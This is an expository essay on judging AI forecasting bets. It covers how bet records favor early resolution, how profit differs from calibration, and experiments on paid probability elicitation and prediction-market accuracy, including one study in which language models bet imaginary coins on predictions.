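Many AI bets have the form "AI will do X by a certain date". The forecaster can win such a bet at any time before the deadline, either because X happens or because the skeptic concludes that it will and concedes, as Barnett and Besiroglu did. The skeptic normally has to wait for the deadline. A record compiled while some bets are still open therefore favors the forecaster.

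Suppose ten bets run for five years, each on an event that has a 50% chance of happening in that time and the same chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened already (statisticians call this a *constant hazard*). The chance that an event has happened by halfway through is 1 − √0.5, or 29%. The expected score at that point is therefore about three wins for forecasters and none for skeptics, although the expected final score is five each.

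Even a highly skilled skeptic looks bad under these conditions. If each event has only a 20% chance of happening, ten bets at the skeptic's usual odds should eventually earn $4,000. But halfway through, the settled bets should on average have lost about $2,100 in total, and there is a 67% chance that the record shows at least one loss and no wins.

Dillon found this pattern in real forecasts. Of 41 Metaculus questions that asked when some AI event would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than users expected. Those seven alone can't show that progress outpaced the forecasts, because questions about events that happen early resolve first. Dillon recognized this selection effect and checked how many of all 41 should have resolved by then. Users had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by that date, and four of those had resolved. Five of the 11 had been given at least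 a 75% chance, and two of those five had resolved. If anything, users had expected events too soon, though the numbers are small and one of the unresolved questions perhaps should have counted as resolved.

The simplest correction is to count a bet only once its deadline has passed, even if someone won it earlier. Paleka and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for datasets that test AI models on past events: keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another broke this rule. Their example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Someone scoring it in 2025 could know the answer was no, but a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

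Bets that run to 2044 can take decades to settle, and the ones that settle first may not be typical of the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament about existential risk in which 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes. All 38 were short-term, so the results can't directly show how accurate anyone's long-term forecasts were.

### Profit, accuracy and calibration

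A profit shows, at most, that a bettor tended to be on the right side of the price. Their probabilities could still have been far off. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60% that the market prices at 50%. Someone who believes the chance is 90% pays 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and makes an average profit of 10 cents. Yet they are badly calibrated, and their expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that a model's estimates can be almost arbitrarily wrong and still make money if they fall on the same side of the price as the truth.

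A bettor can also be well calibrated without making a profit. Imagine 100 AI milestones, half with a true chance of 5% and half with a true chance of 35%. A bettor who can't tell them apart gives each one 20%, while the market prices the first half at 10% and the second at 30%. The bettor is perfectly calibrated, since about 20 of the 100 will happen. But they buy contracts on the first half at 10 cents when those are worth 5 cents, and they bet against the second half at 30 cents when those contracts are worth 35 cents. They lose 5 cents a contract on average in both halves.

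MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains how to split the average Brier score into parts that make the difference visible. The *uncertainty* depends only on how often the events happen. The *resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and improves the score. The last part, which MacKay calls reliability, is the calibration error, and worsens it. With lower scores better, the score is uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error:

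| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor who says 20% every time | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Market prices of 10% and 30% | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.14 |

The market's score loses a little on calibration but gains much more from separating the two groups of milestones. Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, because simple methods that keep adjusting forecasts to past results can produce it. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) calls it "very easy to achieve". With only a few forecasts, the better forecaster can even look less calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is more useful but looks less calibrated, because 20% of the favorites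 won. The second set of forecasts still has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

Scoring a bettor's probabilities can take longer to reveal skill than counting their profits on the same bets. Suppose the skeptic publishes a probability of 20% for each milestone, which is exactly right, and an observer compares the Brier scores with those for the 33.3% implied by the odds. The 20% forecast scores better on average only if the true chance is below the midpoint of the two, 26.7%. So the skeptic must win more than 73.3% of the time to score better than the odds, but only more than 66.7% of the time to make money. The skeptic's expected win rate of 80% exceeds the scoring threshold by half as much as it exceeds the profit threshold, so the number of independent questions needed rises from 36 to 144.

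Scored probabilities are easier to collect than bets, because nobody has to find an opponent or put up money, but it still takes many of them to tell skill from luck. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulated forecaster who knew every true probability competed with one whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of the time over 50 independent questions. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to separate consistent accuracy from lucky guesses, and participants in the original Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, needed nine months to build up such a record.

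In a later analysis of 64 real yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.207 for its users' combined forecasts. That was clearly better than answering 50% every time, but 64 questions were also too few to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated. In Metaculus's simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, even if the questions were independent.

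A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by betting the same amount every time. They might lose a little on many questions where the price is slightly better than their forecast, and win on only a few where the price is badly wrong. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turned AI models' forecasts into trades, on which every model lost money although several were more accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues prove that a bettor can avoid this by sizing each bet by the gap between forecast and price, in a way that matches the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the number of contracts should be proportional to the gap. People who bet on AI in public mostly stake round sums negotiated with one opponent, so their profits are a rougher guide to their accuracy.

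### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called it a fallacy to refuse a single good bet but accept a hundred of them, although this seems reasonable if luck matters less over a long series. He had offered a colleague a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague turned it down but said he would accept a hundred such tosses, because one was not enough for the law of averages to work, while a hundred would make him almost sure to come out ahead.

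His proof works backwards from the last toss. If the colleague would refuse a single toss however much money he had after the first 99, he would refuse the 100th, so he prefers a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same argument he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A high chance of winning isn't enough reason for someone who follows expected utility theory to accept the series, because they must also weigh the small chance of a very large loss.

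The argument assumes that the tosses are independent and that the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Rabin's results suggest that anyone who refused so consistently would be absurdly cautious about larger sums. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be acceptable if the colleague would take single tosses once he was richer, and if losses didn't become unbearable once he was poorer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) later showed that accepting a long series of bets can be consistent with expected utility even if each bet would be unacceptable on its own.

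Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, replies that this doesn't hold under the usual assumption that people become less cautious about a given sum as they get richer. In one of his calculations, a person needs to have at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's tosses and at least $1,103 to accept eleven. So someone who would accept one toss may refuse a larger number. On this account, a skeptic who refuses a single AI bet because of the risk should also refuse a package of them at the same stakes.

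Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses of $2 against $1, which would divide the original risk rather than multiply it. The skeptic could do the same by splitting one $2,000 stake across 36 bets of about $56 each. If the bets are independent, the expected profit is still $400, but the standard deviation falls from $1,200 to $200 and the chance of losing money falls from 20% to 2%. If the bets all depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow, as in the example above, the skeptic has a 25% chance of losing money, and the typical loss is about $770.

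## What experiments show about stakes and honest probability reports

A betting record takes years to build, and even a long one doesn't establish what the bettor believed. Experimenters can avoid both problems by asking about something whose probability anyone can work out, such as a roll of dice. They pay people for their answers, vary the payment, and measure how far the answers are from the correct probability.

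### Paying for a probability

Most of these experiments use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which someone who maximizes their expected payment does best by reporting their true credence. The best-known one, the *quadratic scoring rule*, turns the Brier score into money. With a top payment of $100, a person who reports a probability q receives

100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if the event happens

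100 × (1 − q²) dollars if it does not

Suppose the dishwasher skeptic, who gives the robot a 10% chance, has to answer under this rule:

| Reported chance of success | Payment if the robot succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average payment at a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $90 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $91 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $90 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $87 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |

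The honest report has the highest average. For any credence p, the average payment is

100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²)

and only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q equals p, and any other report reduces the payment.

The rule works like a long series of tiny bets. Raising the report slightly above q increases the payment a little if the event happens and reduces it a little if it doesn't, and this bet breaks even on average if the event's probability is exactly q. A person who cares only about the average payment keeps taking these bets until the report reaches their credence. An observer can therefore learn from a single report what would otherwise take many bets at different odds.

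But a small lie costs little. A report that is 10 percentage points off costs $1 on average, and one that is 20 points off costs $4. If the skeptic reports 20% instead of 10%, he gives up $3 if the robot fails and gains $17 if it succeeds. That trade appeals to someone who dislikes risk, and reporting 50% removes the risk completely.

If the skeptic values the payment logarithmically and ignores their savings, their best report is about 22%. If they also count $10,000 of savings, it is 10.1%. Risk aversion should therefore hardly matter for payments of this size unless people judge small sums in isolation, as Rabin's results on small bets suggest many do.

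### Larger payments and outside interests

Economists had long debated how payment affects people's choices, and Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed the evidence in 1999. But Armantier and Treich wrote in *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010) that they knew of no earlier work that had varied the size of the payments under a proper scoring rule. Theory alone doesn't determine whether larger payments make reports more or less accurate. With the logarithmic values in the example above, multiplying every payment by ten leaves the skeptic's best report at 22%. If people instead become more cautious about a given percentage gain or loss as the sums grow, the best report moves closer to 50%. If they become less cautious, it moves closer to what the skeptic actually believes.

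Armantier and Treich ran their experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the exchange rate let them offer large sums. The 301 participants, all current or former university students, considered 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice, with probabilities between 3% and 90%. For each result they chose one of 149 pairs of payments calculated from the quadratic rule. Armantier and Treich then picked one of the 30 results at random, rolled the dice and paid each participant according to the pair they had chosen for that result.

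In the standard version, participants could earn up to about $9. Their reports were too high for unlikely results, too low for likely ones, and about right near 50%. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary, and its reports were even closer to 50%. A third group was asked to imagine the larger payments but received a flat fee. Its reports were less biased than the standard group's but noisier, and its members more often put a result on the wrong side of 50%.

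Payment thus reduced random error but increased systematic error. Researchers who average many people's answers may prefer the unpaid answers, because random errors tend to cancel out. Someone trying to learn what one skeptic believes can't average the errors away, and might prefer the paid answer even though it is predictably too close to 50%.

Risk aversion can't explain all of the bias. Armantier and Treich described the same probabilities in different ways. For example, they described a 25% chance as rolling a number from 1 to 25, or as the two dice adding up to between 2 and 6. People who follow expected utility theory should treat the two descriptions alike, but the reports about sums were more biased. Armantier and Treich suggest that people react to a probability that is hard to calculate as if it were unknown. If so, the bias could be larger for questions about AI, where forecasters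 have no way to calculate the probability.

Two other groups received a bonus if the result occurred, which gave them an outside interest in it. With a bonus equal to half the top payment, a person who reports 25% gets the same total either way, so risk aversion should pull reports toward 25% instead of 50%. As the theory predicts, reports for likely results fell, and fell further with a larger bonus, though by less than predicted. By the same logic, someone whose shares would soar in an AI boom might understate the chance of one.

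The last two groups could also bet up to about $4.40 on each result. A winning bet returned double the stake in one group and four times the stake in the other. In theory, anyone who bets only part of the money should report 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, whatever they believe. This is because the bet and the report are both ways to buy money that is paid only if the result occurs. In the first group, a dollar costs 50 cents through the bet, while its price through the scoring rule equals the reported probability. If the two prices differ, a person can lower their risk at no cost by buying less at the higher price and more at the lower one until the prices match.

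Participants did not go that far, but they bet heavily on likely results and reported lower probabilities for them than the standard group did. They seem to have used their reports to insure their bets. Someone who bets on AI and also answers a paid forecasting survey could do the same.

Many economics experiments create this opportunity by accident. Participants play a game for money and also earn money by predicting what other players will do, so they can cushion a bad result in the game by predicting it. To measure the effect, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) designed a version without this opportunity in *Belief elicitation in experiments*. They found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was easy to see and worth a lot, many people hedged, and some changed their own play because they expected others to hedge. This is only partly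 reassuring about public AI bets, since bettors such as Manheim openly discuss their hedges.

### Paying in chances of a prize

If risk aversion distorts reports, experimenters can correct for it by rewarding everyone with chances of winning the same prize. Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed such a rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The dollar amounts in the table above become percentages, so a skeptic who reports 10% has a 19% chance of the prize if the robot succeeds and a 99% chance if it fails. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the Brier score is below that number.

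Under the binarized rule, a person either wins the prize or doesn't, so nobody can accept a smaller prize in return for more safety. Anyone who wants the prize should maximize their chance of winning it, and an honest report does that however much they dislike risk. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule, and the binarized rule soon became the standard choice.

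In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly once they understand the rule. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh were told the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10. They then reported the chance of red, with a prize of $8 at stake. To report honestly, they only had to repeat the number they had just seen.

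About 60 people took part in each version, for ten rounds each. The instructions always said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payments:

| What participants learned about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 22% | 20% |
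| Also how the random draw works, in words | 25% | 28% |
| Also the exact chance of winning for every possible report | 42% | 53% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 33% | 40% |

Showing participants their exact chances of winning nearly doubled the share of false reports. Most of the increase came from reports that erred toward 50% when the true chance was not 50%, which rose from 6% to 28%. In another version of the experiment, participants saw their chance of winning only after each round. Their share of false reports rose from 22% at the start to 34% in the last two rounds, after they had seen how the payments worked.

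The numbers on the screen make a false report look tempting. For a participant who knows that red has an 80% chance, reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of the prize from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. One participant wrote that they had stuck to reporting 50% at first because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever color the urn was.

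The calculator prevented some of these mistakes, so difficulty with arithmetic was part of the cause. Risk aversion doesn't seem to have been, because participants who were more cautious in a separate test were no more likely to report falsely. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzes the original data and confirms the bias toward 50%. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule online, again with 60 people in each version. When the true chance was not 50%, explaining the payments raised the share of false reports from 26% to 39%.

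The temptation to misreport is greatest for extreme beliefs, which are common in disputes about AI. A skeptic who gives an event a 1% chance but reports 11% raises their chance of the prize from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it by only about one percentage point if it doesn't. On average, the false report lowers their chance of the prize by one percentage point, the same as when someone who believes 45% reports 55%. But 11% is eleven times the probability the skeptic actually believes, and that difference would be very important to anyone planning for a disaster.

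The same bias can hide a disagreement between two groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. Men put their chance of finishing first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well when participants did not see the exact payments, but only 4 points higher when they did. The 4-point gap could have been chance, and with 142 participants across the two versions, the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant either, though it fits the pattern from the urns. If researchers paid AI skeptics and forecasters under a rule like this, the two sides might seem to agree more than they do.

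### Is it better to pay or just to ask?

Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people reported more accurately when paid under a proper scoring rule than when paid nothing for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) suggests otherwise. It compared the binarized rule with simply asking people, and with a lottery method that gives them either a bet on the event or a random chance of the same prize, whichever is better according to their report.

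Both paid methods took more time and effort than unpaid answers and were less accurate, with the binarized rule reducing accuracy more than the lottery method. People who were better at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the lottery method, but not under the binarized rule. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found the lottery method hard often tried harder and became more accurate as a result.

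When people repeat a probability they already know, they have little reason to lie apart from the payment. In a public dispute, they may also answer to support their side, so paying for correct answers could help more. In separate experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues and Markus Prior and colleagues paid American partisans for correct answers to factual questions. In both, the gap between the parties' answers shrank. One explanation is that some partisans had been giving answers that favored their party while knowing, or at least suspecting, that they were wrong.

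People in the AI debate also belong to camps, and some may overstate a probability out of loyalty. But a smaller gap between two camps doesn't prove that either has become more honest, because the experiments with urns show that a payment rule can push people's answers toward the middle. Researchers can check whether paid answers about the unemployment rate moved toward the true figure, but the answer to a question about AI in 2035 isn't known yet, so there they can see only that the two sides moved closer together.

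Paying partisans can also improve their answers only to the extent that they have better ones to give. A voter may know the unemployment rate and decline to say it, but nobody knows when robots will do the dishes. At best, payment would reveal how likely someone actually thinks an outcome is, and skeptics and forecasters might still disagree widely.

### Does a bigger stake mean more confidence?

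In Armantier and Treich's experiment, participants chose how much to bet as well as what probability to report. They bet more on likely results than on unlikely ones, but on average they still bet some money on unlikely results and held some back on likely ones. The size of a bet was therefore a rough guide to how likely they thought a result was.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports a similar experiment with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, they only predicted yes or no. In the betting runs, they also bet imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with one million and risking at most 100,000 at a time. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions in total.

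The betting runs were slightly more accurate, with 81.5% of predictions correct compared with 79.1%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .089), since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time. The relationship between stakes and accuracy was much clearer:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
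| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Todasco concludes that the stakes revealed how confident the models were, but much of the pattern could have arisen because the models had more coins to bet as they became more accurate. Each run had four rounds of 150 bets, and the models learned after each round which predictions had been right. Their average accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while their average holdings grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round.

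A model that divided its coins equally among the bets in each round would have shown no more confidence in one prediction than in another. Its stakes would still have been larger in later rounds, at about 7,000 to 10,000 coins in the first two, when accuracy averaged 77%, and about 17,000 to 29,000 in the last two, when accuracy averaged 86%. Those accuracy rates are close to the 76% and 89% in the middle rows of the table. The 170 largest bets are harder to explain this way, because their 99% accuracy is well above the average for any round.

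Todasco's control runs did not ask the models for percentages, so the experiment can't show whether stakes reveal more about a model's confidence than a direct question would. Because the coins were imaginary, it also can't show how people behave with their own money. Still, its stakes are easier to compare than those in public AI bets, because each model chose many stakes from one budget at the same odds.

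### Questions with no answer yet

Danz and colleagues could identify a false report because they knew the right answer. But if someone gives an AI milestone a 40% chance, nobody can tell whether they believe 40%, believe 30% and have shifted their answer toward 50%, or believe 60% and are understating it. Experimenters can still pay for a forecast once the outcome is known, but the forecaster may have to wait ten years for the money. If the question is about a global catastrophe, the money may be worthless by then.

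Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a scoring rule still rewards honesty when the answer has only some chance of being scored. A researcher could therefore ask about ten milestones without knowing which will be settled soon, and pay for those that are. But the incentive shrinks with the chance of being scored. If that chance is 10%, misstating a probability by 10 percentage points under a $100 quadratic rule costs ten cents on average.

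Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check, and finds the evidence for them sparse and weak, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants. One of the simpler ones, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards people for predicting what another group will say. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of it with 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts. People who were told they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters were more accurate than people who were simply asked for their forecasts.

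Reciprocal scoring could fail in a dispute about AI because the two sides don't trust the same experts. In the energy forecasts that Kwa compared, the median AI expert thought a sudden jump far more likely than the median superforecaster did. If that AI expert were paid to predict the superforecasters' answer, they should give the superforecasters' low figure, which would reveal nothing about their own belief. Reciprocal scoring can bring out private information when everyone expects the reference group to be close to the truth, but the two sides here disagree about whether it is.

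These experiments also don't measure how an audience affects people's reports. Most participants answered short questions for researchers they didn't know, often in sessions of little more than an hour, and had no public position to defend. People who bet on AI under their own names may gain followers by sounding certain, or lose readers' trust by being wrong. Under a quadratic rule with a top payment of $100, exaggerating by 20 points costs $4 on average. If the exaggeration brought publicity worth $200, the top payment would have to be $5,000 to cancel out the gain. In Burkina Faso, however, larger payments moved people's reports further from the truth.

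## How betting markets compare with unpaid forecasts

In an online betting market, usually called a *prediction market*, hundreds or thousands of people can bet on the same event by trading contracts that pay $1 if it happens. A contract bought for 20 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 20% chance of happening. Thousands of these contracts settle every year, far more than two people betting on AI could settle in a lifetime. Researchers can therefore use markets to test two common assumptions about two-person bets: that risking money makes forecasts more accurate, and that the odds show what the bettors believe.

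### Real money and play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two websites that offered the same bets on American football. TradeSports users risked their own money, about $7,500 in total on an average contract, while NewsFutures users traded play money that the site gave them. For 208 games in the 2003 season, the researchers took each site's last price before noon on game day as that site's forecast.

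A forecast's error was the probability it gave to the losing team. The average error was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a free online contest, where 1,947 people stated a probability for each game. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th, the real-money market 12th, and the average of the contestants' forecasts 39th.

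Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money cancelled out. It gives traders more reason to do research, but also gives more influence to people who are rich for unrelated reasons. On NewsFutures, people could get rich only by predicting well, and some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

Football was an easy test for play money, because newspapers and television already tell fans most of what a paid researcher could find out. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, which left little room for either to be more accurate. The play money also had some value, because the richest traders could use it to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The lead researcher was also the chief executive of NewsFutures. Real money may matter more outside sports. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a later study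 in which it improved accuracy for other kinds of events.

### Trading compared with stating a probability

A larger experiment came out of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The market used play money, and participants earned gift certificates for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

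Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasters' stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined figure for past miscalibration. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the experiment, wrote in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American) that this method reduced errors by 10% to 20%. Its advantage was largest at the start of long questions, and most questions about AI are now at that stage.

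Part of that advantage came from the type of market. Traders in the 2017 experiment had to find someone willing to take the other side of each trade. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared this design with one in which a computer program always quotes a price, using 147 questions and more than 1,300 traders. On the tournament's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, the program-run market scored 0.211 and the market without the program scored 0.245. The difference tended to be larger on questions with few traders.

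The next season, the researchers ran the better type of market alongside team forecasts on 136 questions. They also separated ordinary participants from an elite group, most of whom had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season:

| | Ordinary participants | Elite participants |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team forecasts, statistically combined | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Only the differences between the columns were too large to be chance. Choosing good forecasters improved accuracy by about 21%, even though the elite groups were less than a third the size of the others.

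The tournament also provided evidence on how well profits measure a trader's skill. Among ordinary participants, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.20 for traders and 0.38 for people who stated probabilities. Atanasov and colleagues had expected profits to be the less reliable measure, because one large bet can account for much of what a trader gains or loses. Still, when the very best traders joined the elite group and switched to stating probabilities, they did as well as its other new members.

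None of these experiments tested large sums of real money, as Atanasov acknowledged. Good Judgment's more recent *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the company's superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money exchange, on central banks' interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.135 to Polymarket's 0.159. But Good Judgment was grading its own forecasters, and many of the 1,756 daily forecasts concerned the same meetings, so they were far from independent.

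Forecasters can also combine the two methods. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that market prices and people's self-reported beliefs together gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone. The prices therefore didn't reflect everything people knew and were willing to say for free.

### What a price reveals about traders' beliefs

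An accurate price can still reveal little about what the traders think. Manski (2005) worked out what can be inferred about traders' beliefs from a price if they care only about expected profit and each bets their whole budget (*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*).

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and a contract on the dishwasher robot costs 20 cents. A trader who gives the robot more than a 20% chance spends $100 on 500 contracts. A trader who gives it less than 20% takes the other side at 80 cents, so $100 buys 125 contracts. Every contract needs a trader on each side, so the market balances when four traders bet against the robot for each one who bets on it. The price therefore shows that 20 traders put the robot's chance above 20% and 80 put it below, but not how far above or below.

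The average belief is lowest if the 80 skeptics are certain that the robot will fail and the 20 forecasters put its chance only just above 20%. It is then about 0.2 × 20%, or 4%. The average is highest if the forecasters are certain of success and the skeptics are just below 20%, which gives 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%. In general, a price π is compatible with any average belief between

π² and 2π − π²

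At a price of 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%. At 2 cents, it is 0.04% to about 4%, which is narrow in percentage points, but the highest estimate of the risk is still about 100 times the lowest.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that traders who bet everything they have are an extreme case, because people who dislike risk bet less. If traders value money logarithmically, they follow the Kelly rule, and the number of contracts they want is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price. Among equally wealthy traders, someone whose belief is 10 points above the price then buys as many contracts as someone 10 points below it sells. Buying and selling therefore balance when the price equals the average belief. Richer traders' beliefs count for more in the average.

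Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief. They noted that the gap might be larger if beliefs were very widely spread, especially if those beliefs formed two separate clusters.

Beliefs about AI sometimes form two clusters. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project in which forecasters concerned about AI and forecasters skeptical of the danger held structured discussions about their disagreement, without betting. The two groups remained far apart.

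The energy forecasts that Kwa compared show how much this could matter. Suppose some traders give a sudden jump in energy use a 30% chance, like the median AI expert, and the rest give it 1%, roughly like the median superforecaster. The price depends on how much of the money each group holds and how boldly the traders bet:

| Share of the money held by traders who believe 30% | Average belief, weighted by money | Price if traders follow the Kelly rule | Price if traders bet everything |
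|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5% | 15.5 cents | 30 cents |
| 20% | 6.8% | 6.8 cents | 20 cents |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.9 cents | 10 cents |

In the first row, the skeptics who bet everything run out of money before they can push the price below 30 cents. In the other two rows, the price in the last column equals the forecasters' share of the money. A reader who saw a price of 20 cents might conclude that traders thought the chance was about 20%, although none of them did.

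Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument "something of a red herring" because a price should be judged by how well it predicts the event. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know whether energy use will jump, but it doesn't help someone using the price to learn what skeptics and forecasters believe.

### How often a 20-cent event happens

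Whether prices predict well also depends on the subject and on how far away the outcome is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States. For each subject and time before closing, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If a is zero and b is 1, events happen as often as their prices imply. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

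The table shows the values of b for Kalshi. The last column gives the chance that corresponds to a 20-cent price, calculated from b assuming that a is zero.

| Subject | b in the last hour | b more than a month ahead | Chance implied by 20 cents, more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.36 | 13% |
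| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 21% |

If contracts on AI milestones behaved like those on politics, a distant milestone priced at 20 cents would have less than half the chance its price implies. But Le didn't measure AI separately. Kalshi's six subjects don't include it, and Polymarket's contracts on technology launches fell into a miscellaneous group that Le left out of the comparison. The longest period in the table also starts at one month, while many AI bets run for years.

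The play-money markets in the forecasting tournament had a similar bias. Atanasov and colleagues used the previous season's results to choose a correction equivalent to setting b at 1.32, which improved the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161. That is close to the elite teams' score of 0.156, and the teams' combined forecasts already included such a correction.

Economists have several explanations for this bias, and Le's data aren't enough to distinguish between them. One comes from Manski's model, in which traders bet either all their money or none of it. Even if the traders' average belief is right, a bet on an unlikely event can be overpriced because the skeptics have run out of money to bet against it.

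Le also compared small trades with large ones. In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less accurate for large trades, with b at 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. In standard theory, large trades should make prices more accurate, because people with private information bet more. Size made almost no difference in the other five subjects, and the political pattern was not reliable on Polymarket. Since 100 contracts cost less than $100, the large trades cover the same range of sums as public AI bets, and bigger stakes at this scale didn't make prices more accurate.

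### When trading makes a price worse

People who disagree with a market price can profit by correcting it, but only if they know something the price doesn't reflect. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 play-money markets on the website Manifold in which users asked about their own futures, for example whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved yes, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. In markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. The difference between the two types shrank to 2.2 points when the researchers compared markets at the same price.

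Earlier laboratory research suggested that other people would correct a person's optimism, since observers tend to consider how similar plans have turned out. On Manifold, prices for personal goals were not too high when the markets opened, but they became too high within a day of trading, even when the person with the goal never traded. During that day, traders lowered the prices for outside events toward the rate at which such events happen, but they barely did so for personal goals. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced.

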